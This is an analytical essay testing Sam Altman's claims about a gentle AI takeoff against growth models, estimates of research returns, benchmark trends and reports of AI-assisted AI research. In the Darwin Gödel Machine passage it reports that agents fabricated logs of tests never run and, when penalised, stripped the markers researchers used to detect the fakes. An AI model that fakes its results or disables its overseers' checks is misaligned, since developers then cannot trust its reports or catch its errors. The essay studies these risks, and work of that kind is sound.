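The best defense of Altman is that two takeoffs are under way at different speeds. The slides for the talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish the capabilities takeoff, which is how fast AI improves around the human level, from the impact takeoff, which is how fast its effect on the world grows. AI laboratories could be close to superintelligence while offices and shops carry on much as before, because companies take years to change how they work.

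Altman has come to hold roughly this view. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and called the prospect stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He was talking about the laboratories, where OpenAI's models were speeding up its research. In May he described businesses' adoption of AI as "still very early" in CommBank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). Later that year he told the podcaster David Senra that after GPT-4 he had expected much more disruption, much sooner. He said he had been wrong because "the economy just has so much inertia", and he was grateful for that inertia because it would make the transition "smoother and slower". Calcalist's *Sam Altman admits he underestimated how slowly the economy would embrace AI* noted that this explanation was convenient for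 a company whose revenue growth had slowed. His claim should therefore be checked against other evidence, but many people with no financial stake in AI agree that economies absorb technology slowly.

The reply removes the contradiction, because if effects lag behind abilities, an uneventful daily life shows little about how close the laboratories are to superintelligence. Inertia might even make the takeoff count as slow under Christiano's test. If it delayed the first one-year doubling of world output until well after superintelligence, a four-year doubling could still come first. But Christiano wanted to know whether weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, and on this account it would not have.

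Altman's gentle takeoff depends on inertia lasting once superintelligence exists. His examples of inertia are human habits, such as buying from the same company and using the same tools in the same way. These habits slow down an AI that has to be sold to people and fitted into their work. They would do much less to slow an AI that ran its own companies, or the robots in Altman's essay that operate a whole supply chain and build more robots. Yudkowsky agrees that the economy resists new technology, but disagrees with Altman about whether that resistance would hold back a superintelligence. His example was vaccines, which researchers could already design in a day, while approval and delivery took the rest of the time. He expected such delays to last until an AI was capable enough to get round the bureaucracy, with growth staying on trend until then and the end coming suddenly.

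A slow economy also delivers little of what made a slow takeoff attractive to OpenAI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman explained that the company preferred an early AGI and a slow takeoff for reasons besides spare computing power. An early start would make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe and give society time to adapt. Christiano, who had an exact idea of what "slow" might mean, was among those who reviewed drafts. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* later treated the preference for an early AGI and a slow takeoff as an assumption behind OpenAI's whole strategy. One reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, was suspicious of it because releasing ChatGPT seemed to have brought AGI closer while making coordination harder.

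The time available for safety research depends on how fast AI improves, not on how fast businesses buy it. People also have less chance to adapt if the laboratories are far ahead. OpenAI wanted them to "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of each generation of AI and adjust the rules as they went, but they would be gaining that experience on systems much weaker than the ones they will have to govern. Altman warned in 2023 that a transition that began slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", but he left this qualification out of the 2025 essay. His remark in New Delhi moves his forecast for the laboratories towards an early AGI with a fast takeoff, and away from the combination OpenAI had called the safest.

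## One smooth curve or an intelligence explosion

Altman's third claim is that progress follows one smooth exponential curve. His fourth claim, that AI already helps to improve AI, suggests a different curve, because self-reinforcing growth can be faster than exponential.

### The same view from every date

Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year, so it grows by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, every five years. For an observer in 2025, the measure was about 3% of its current level five years ago and will be 32 times its current level five years from now. An observer in 2020 or 2030 would find the same ratios, so the past always looks flat and the future steep.

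Altman is right about this, but, as Seth objected, the steepness of the curve ahead isn't evidence of a critical point. Someone on the same curve in 1995 could have claimed, with as much reason as Altman in 2025, that humanity had passed a threshold. An exponential can have a threshold only if something other than the curve creates it, as water's boiling point of 100 °C does when water warms at a steady rate, and Altman names nothing of that kind.

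He also writes that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating", which sounds like faster than exponential growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute from relative growth rates. A quantity that doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4, gains more each year in absolute terms, but its relative growth stays at 100%. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, so Altman's sentence is consistent with his curve only if he means absolute growth.

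Altman never says what is growing, and the shape of a curve depends on the scale used to measure it. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) uses chess as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds grow exponentially, and neither description is more correct. Changing the scale this way keeps a smooth curve smooth, but it can turn an exponential into something else.

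The confidence in smooth curves comes mostly from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whom Yudkowsky named as the advocate of the accelerating-change school. Kurzweil's curve was steeper than Altman's. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought in 2001 that the long-run data already showed double exponential growth. An example is a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every ten years, reaching 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. This curve has no jumps, but it does not look the same from every date, and anyone who used the first decade to predict the fourth would badly underestimate the growth. Altman warned about this kind of function in 2017.

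Kurzweil did not predict infinite growth. He found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world, and he preferred the double exponential partly because it stays finite at every date.

### Three kinds of growth

Models of self-improving AI often start from a single equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*ᵖ

Here *A* is the level of capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *c* sets the overall speed, and *p* sets how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. If *p* is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times add up to a finite total. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. For a quantity that starts at 1, that date is

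*t* = 1 / (*c* × (*p* − 1))

The table shows all three cases with *A* starting at 1 and *c* set to 0.7 a year, so the exponential case doubles about once a year.

| Time | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 10 years | 20 | 1,100 | No value: infinite at about 2.9 years |

With *p* at 1.5, the first doubling takes ten months, the second seven and the third five. After a year the three curves are still close together, and a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart. The hyperbola is also smooth until it ends, so smoothness alone is not enough to distinguish the future Altman describes from an intelligence explosion.

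Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model reaches infinity on some date, it must stop matching the world before then. He adds that real feedback loops would fall short of infinity because each trip round the loop takes time. He calls the time each trip takes the generation time, and illustrates it with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In that model, AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

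Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero length. Training a frontier model now takes about three months. If no round could be shorter than that, only four would fit into a year, each would add a finite amount, and the total would stay finite. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gain per round kept rising. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop would most likely produce this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite.

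### How strongly research feeds on itself

The value of *p* for AI research depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. More efficient software lets the same chips do more AI work. Once AI does all the research, the same chips can therefore run more AI researchers.

Suppose that software efficiency has just doubled, and the automated workforce with it. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency requires total research effort to grow fourfold, or twice as many times over as the workforce has grown, so it takes twice as long as the last. If *r* is 1, the effort needed and the workforce grow in step, and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, total effort has to grow only 1.4-fold, and the doubled workforce gets there in 71% of the time. The general rule is

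time for the next doubling / time for the last = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The ratio falls below 1 when *r* exceeds 1, and from then on progress accelerates. This rule assumes that two researchers do twice the work of one. Under that assumption, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, and the right-hand column of the table above shows the case where *r* is 2. But researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists account for with an exponent *λ*. A second exponent, *β*, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Then *r* is *λ*/*β* and *p* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, and both still pass 1 at the same point.

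Several researchers have tried to estimate *r* from the history of AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth in published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty on both sides of 1. Forethought cites another estimate, 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the one before, and at the top, about 60% as long.

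Even the central estimates imply very different futures. In the worked equation, the curve reaches infinity after three years if *r* is 1.9 and after more than eight and a half if *r* is 1.2. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate what would happen if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster, and a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The paper, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, describes such an acceleration as "a qualitative shift" from the largely steady progress of recent years. That is hard to reconcile with the single curve in Altman's essay.

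Ho and Whitfill put little trust in their own numbers because counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. They therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research. If staff get the remaining third, *r* is about 0.96, just under the threshold.

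A larger correction is needed because automation adds researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight and its supply is fixed, *r* shrinks to a third of its value, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. A software explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them predict more.

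Another limitation is that most of these models describe growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably change little. Smarter researchers might achieve far more than extra copies would, which would raise *r*, but intelligence may also be harder to increase than efficiency, which would lower it.

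The estimates are also less independent than they look. Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote both *Three types of intelligence explosion* and Chan and colleagues' paper, which takes its figures from Ho and Whitfill. Whitfill also helped write the economic model behind a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In that note, METR (2026) lists several ways an acceleration might fade, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Its researchers know least about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is the link that matters most here.

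All these calculations start from full automation, which no company has reached. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, says "we are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor, and that reaching that point is not inevitable. Until full automation, an *r* above 1 means only that an explosion would be possible later, if people were no longer part of the process.

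### The loops in Altman's essay

Altman's loops in research, investment and robot-building do not quite match Forethought's three loops in software, chip technology and chip production. His research loop covers both software and chip technology, and his robot-building loop falls under chip production.

The table gives Forethought's figures for each loop. The odds are for acceleration by that loop alone, ignoring regulation and conflict. The last column shows how far each loop could raise effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency) before reaching physical limits. Forethought calls both sets of numbers very rough.

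| Altman's version | Forethought's loop | Main delay in each round | Odds of acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds better algorithms | Software | About three months to train a model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| AI finds new computing hardware | Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Robots build robots, chip plants and data centres | Chip production | Years to build a chip plant | 80% | A hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

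Software is the fastest of the loops but the least likely to accelerate, while the slowest loop is the most likely to. If software does accelerate, it could transform the pace of progress within months. Its main obstacles are the supply of chips for experiments, the length of training runs and possibly data. Chan and colleagues note that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. AI research is better placed than biology in this respect, because AI agents can quickly test whether a change to a program helped.

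Thorstad cites an economic study that found the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going by spending far more on research. But a fall in productivity does not imply an *r* below 1. According to Forethought, each doubling of all the resources put into hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those resources include equipment as well as researchers, so the figure for thinking alone would be lower, but Forethought still expects it to exceed 1.

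Robots can keep growing exponentially in number without any new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so *p* starts at about 1. Any improvement in their design raises it, while scarce raw materials would lower it. The main drag is the wait for new chip plants, which better construction methods could shorten.

The investment loop has no counterpart in Forethought's scheme, because people still do the work. Any successful business grows by reinvesting its revenue, and it stops doubling when its customers or lenders run out of money. Forethought reports that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply that revenue a thousandfold, far more than customers could pay unless AI had transformed the economy first.

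Forethought considers three combinations of these loops fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology do not accelerate by themselves. Progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as robots and factories contribute, until effective compute doubles within months or less. In the bumpy scenario, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then stalls, and hardware drives slower growth afterward. In the rapid scenario, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in the other loops.

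Only the gradual scenario resembles Altman's smooth curve, and even in that scenario the doubling time shrinks. The bumpy scenario contradicts him most directly, because people would live through a burst, a lull and a second acceleration.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect any of these loops to keep accelerating until self-improving AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

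Part of Thorstad's case is about the burden of proof, because hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary thing to predict. In a Bostrom model he discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A 1960 paper fitted the same kind of curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

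Thorstad then gives reasons to expect AI to slow down in the same way. Ideas get harder to find, as they have in medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly but the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms impose physical limits. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

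The point about ideas getting harder to find has the clearest answer, which is that estimates of *r* already include the growing difficulty of research, because they compare results with all the effort that went into getting them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue on this basis that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper adds that standard models of economic growth produce hyperbolic growth even with strongly diminishing returns, as long as the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons to demand a strong argument, not as decisive.

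Another commenter objected that bottlenecks in AI are rarely independent. A company that is short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. Such substitutions help with some shortages, but they do not make a three-month training run finish in a day. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation keeps hard-to-automate tasks from holding back progress, but say nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

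Thorstad's last argument is weaker than it was. His evidence includes studies in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and he asked believers for a measure of performance that grows exponentially. Ord's observation about ratings shows that those linear gains are exponential on another scale. METR has since published a measure, the time horizon, that grows exponentially without conversion.

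The demand for evidence that acceleration will last is harder to meet. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small increases in design ability bring large improvements in the machines designed, citing the difference between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replied that this example comes from one moment, near the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Estimates of *r* draw on many more data points, but these also come from a period when people did the research. They cannot show that *r* would still exceed 1 after software had improved a millionfold.

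If Thorstad is right, his objections also count against Altman's curve. Altman hopes for exponential growth all the way through superintelligence, which would have to continue even as new ideas get harder to find and physical limits get closer. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, because more agents and computing power also bring more repetition and waste. That future would be gentler than the one Altman describes, but without exponential growth or a takeoff.

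### How smooth progress has been

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If progress had followed one exponential, the horizon would have the same doubling time in every period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found three different ones:

| Period, up to January 2026 | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
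|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The difference adds up quickly. METR measured a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Growth at the long-run rate would have brought that to about 80 minutes by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, but METR measured 214 minutes for that model. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the long-run rate implies about two and a half hours, but METR estimated about twelve hours.

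The steepest figure calls for caution, partly because it rests on only two years of models. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, although over eight doublings a correction of that size changes the doubling time by only a few days. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), using the stricter horizon at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, found a doubling time of 4.2 months. That is still much shorter than the long-run average but gives no sign that the doubling time is continuing to fall. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. The best models reached that limit in spring 2026, so these tasks can't reliably show any further acceleration.

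The time horizon can also make steady progress look explosive. Ord compares it to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose an AI fails in 4% of working hours and its failure rate falls by one percentage point each year. The average time between failures rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100, and in the fourth year it becomes infinite. The AI is then perfectly reliable at one kind of work, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at other kinds of work. Accelerating growth in the time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it appears.

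The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, provides a second check. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about eight before. The rate has looked steady since then. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months apart, imply about 16.

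The index therefore shows a bend in 2024 with a fairly straight line on either side. The commenter who defended Thorstad's paper under Harris's summary distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. The index shows accelerated growth, whereas a fully automated loop with an *r* above 1 would produce accelerating growth.

Training models to reason at length before answering, a method that human researchers found, is the most likely cause of the bend. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024, and Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration in algorithmic progress. If reasoning models caused the bend, then a single good idea can change the slope, and one exponential does not describe even the few years that Altman asks his readers to remember.

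### A threshold or an exponential

Altman needs the loops to be strong enough to justify the word "takeoff" but weak enough to keep growth on the same exponential curve. If AI research accelerates itself with an *r* above 1 and nothing else holds it back, doubling times shrink, and the ease of the past five years is a poor guide to the next five. If the loops are too weak to change the doubling time, growth stays exponential, but an exponential curve looks the same from every date and so gives no reason to say that anything began in 2025.

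He could reply that the loops keep the exponential going. Moore's law lasted for decades only because companies kept hiring more researchers, and AI could take over when they can no longer hire fast enough. This view is coherent and explains how self-improvement could produce a smooth curve. But an automated loop that exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research needs an *r* of exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case because the slightest change in either direction upsets the balance. An *r* below 1 is enough if people and chips keep being added from outside the loop, but growth then depends on those additions, and humanity has not passed a point beyond which progress sustains itself.

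A curve that steepens gradually is a better solution. In the path Ord describes, progress begins as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a second, much faster exponential, and later it levels off as AI approaches some limit. The whole path is smooth, but it contains a threshold where AI begins to raise the growth rate. On this reading, "the takeoff has started" means that AI has begun to shorten the doubling time, which measurements could confirm or refute.

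While the growth rate is climbing, the curve does not justify the reassurance that Altman draws from it. The view ahead is steeper from each date than from the one before, so people cannot infer from a manageable past that the future will be manageable too.

A gentle start would not show whether an intelligence explosion will follow. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction arithmetic, a feedback loop of strength *k* multiplies the pace of human progress by 1/(1 − *k*). Raising *k* from 0 to 0.5 doubles the pace. The next doubling takes a rise of only 0.25, and the one after that only 0.125. If automation raised *k* at a steady rate, people would notice little acceleration until *k* got close to 1.

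How manageable this path would be depends mainly on how fast the second exponential is. It might be twice as fast as progress today, or ten times as fast, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Forethought puts the theoretical limit at about a hundred times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. All of these curves are smooth, and the shortest possible generation time strongly affects which one would occur. Ord suggests governments might require frontier laboratories to report how long each round of training now takes.

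## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Altman's claim that AI already helps to improve AI is easier to check than his other four because it concerns current work. He calls the present stage a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. As METR notes, some, including Elon Musk, use it whenever a model's abilities help to produce better models. Others require this feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

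Altman is plainly right under the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement but plainly wrong under Anthropic's, as he concedes with the word "larval". *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers an intermediate test. It counts a gain as recursive if the next system, built with the present one's help, needs less effort to achieve another gain of similar size, and it counts self-improvement as recursive only if such gains continue along a series of systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that AI can take a growing part in research without any such series starting.

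### Three systems from 2025

In May and June 2025, researchers published three systems that used AI to improve AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that evolves computer programs. Google's Gemini language models alter some of the best programs found so far, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best go into the next round. The models and the evaluator stay the same throughout.

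One of these programs sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. But total training time fell by only 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up roughly 5% of that time, which is the most that any faster version could have saved. Optimising a routine like this now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Google also recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing power with a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found.

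People still did a good deal of the work. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), users typically supply the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an AI agent rewrite its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so this system tests each change instead. The agent is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and a way of working. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code. The system archives every version that can still edit code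 and picks the next parents from the archive, so a weak version can still have strong descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes and never improved itself, and its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the better agents were also better at making further improvements, which is good evidence of recursive gain. The new features helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the run, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

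The starting agent was deliberately simple, though, and the final one did about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Kahn thought this work supported Altman's claim, but he also reported a flaw in the system. Agents sometimes produced fake logs of tests they had never run. When the researchers rewarded the system for producing fewer fakes, some versions scored well by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect fakes. This kind of loop improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what its designers want.

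Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This performance is a closer measure of recursive gain than a score on programming tasks.

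*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, the third system from 2025, which changes the model itself. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. Training on those notes changes the model's weights, and it then answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. An outer loop trains the model to write more notes of the kind that led to better answers.

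| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before practice at writing them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after practice | 47.0% |

On visual puzzles, practice raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because the small model could solve them with the right settings. With settings that people had designed, the success rate was 100%.

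In SEAL the model chooses the training data and some settings, but the procedure that updates its weights stays fixed, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out. The questions and answers also came from outside the model. The model's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of practice, and later rounds added less and less. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. SEAL therefore shows that a model can help rewrite its own weights, but not that the gains build on one another for long.

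### The frozen-weights objection

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that the models people use do not improve themselves. A model's billions of weights are fixed once training ends. Even the model behind the break-in at Hugging Face learned nothing from it, because its weights did not change. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with new data that people have curated, tens of thousands of specialist chips and enormous amounts of energy. Riemer and Peter grant that models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the systems around them, but point out that all of this happens inside a loop that people started.

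The reply is that the loop runs from one generation of models to the next. One model helps write the code and run the experiments that produce its successor, which can then do the same work better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself, and can come from AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers working together. Good's 1965 argument already had this form, since his ultraintelligent machine designed better machines without needing to alter itself.

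The reply succeeds, and Riemer and Peter themselves concede nearly everything that Altman means by "larval". Frozen weights still slow the process, because a model's discoveries cannot make it smarter until the next training run, which takes about three months. They also give people some control, because people can decline to start the next run. So the objection weakens the claim that we are past the event horizon more than the claim that AI is helping to improve AI.

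### What the laboratories report

The systems of 2025 were research projects with narrow goals, but by 2026 AI was doing much of the everyday work at AI laboratories. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

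AI does best when somebody has set the goal and a test can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

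AI's ability to choose what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of the best model of April 2026 in 64%. The trend is informative, but the percentages make the models look better than they are, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly.

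In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate was 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any bias in their judgement would bias the index. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements. Its agents still often needed human help with longer tasks.

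Outside researchers have found a limit to what AI agents can do in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. The sample is small, but the questions came from real research, and the judges knew the subject well and did not work for the company that made the model.

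The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar view of OpenAI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models have improved steeply elsewhere. His reading and the laboratories' figures can both be correct, because AI may be taking over engineering very quickly while making little progress on the judgement that determines whether a whole project succeeds.

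Anthropic replies that great ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never acquires good judgement. The size of the speedup would depend on how long the remaining human work takes.

### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose that AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 1 − *s* of its former time, so it can run at most

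1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. With *s* at 0.26, the limit is about 1.35 times. With *s* at 0.8, it is five times. AI does take some time, though, and the right-hand column of the table shows what happens if it does its share only three times as fast as people did.

| Share of the work, *s* | Speed-up if AI takes no time | Speed-up if AI is three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
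| 80% | 5 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.5 |

Altman imagines researchers doing ten years' work in a year, or in a month. By this formula, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work for the first and more than 99% for the second, even if it did its share instantly.

Neither of Anthropic's percentages can be put directly into the formula, because *s* is a share of the time that research used to take. The 80% figure is a share of code, but engineers also spend time deciding what to build, reviewing code and waiting for experiments to finish, and writing code faster does not shorten those waits. Some of Claude's code also does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such fixes are useful, but they raise Claude's share of the code without saving anyone four years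 of work.

The 26% figure is closer to what the formula needs, but the true value of *s* could be lower, because the figure counts work that Claude leads and people still spend time supervising that work. It could also be higher, because AI helps with much of the other 74%.

Anthropic expects the human share of the work to shrink until people spend most of their time setting direction, which it says is a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction were 5%, the overall speedup could be at most twentyfold. But Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it.

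The pace of progress provides a check that does not depend on anyone's estimate of *s*. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 15 points a year, even though AI has taken on far more of the work in that time. AI may still have contributed, since progress might have slowed without it.

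### Two or three times more productive

Altman reported in June 2025 that scientists were already saying they were "two or three times more productive" than before AI. For that to be true, AI would have to save them at least half to two-thirds of their working time.

In an exchange thezvi quotes in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether scientists' wages should then be two or three times higher too. When another user, Abram, asked why, Hanson answered, "Supply and demand." In a competitive market, employers bid for workers until pay roughly matches what one more worker adds. If each scientist produced three times as much of something valuable, rival employers should offer far more to hire one.

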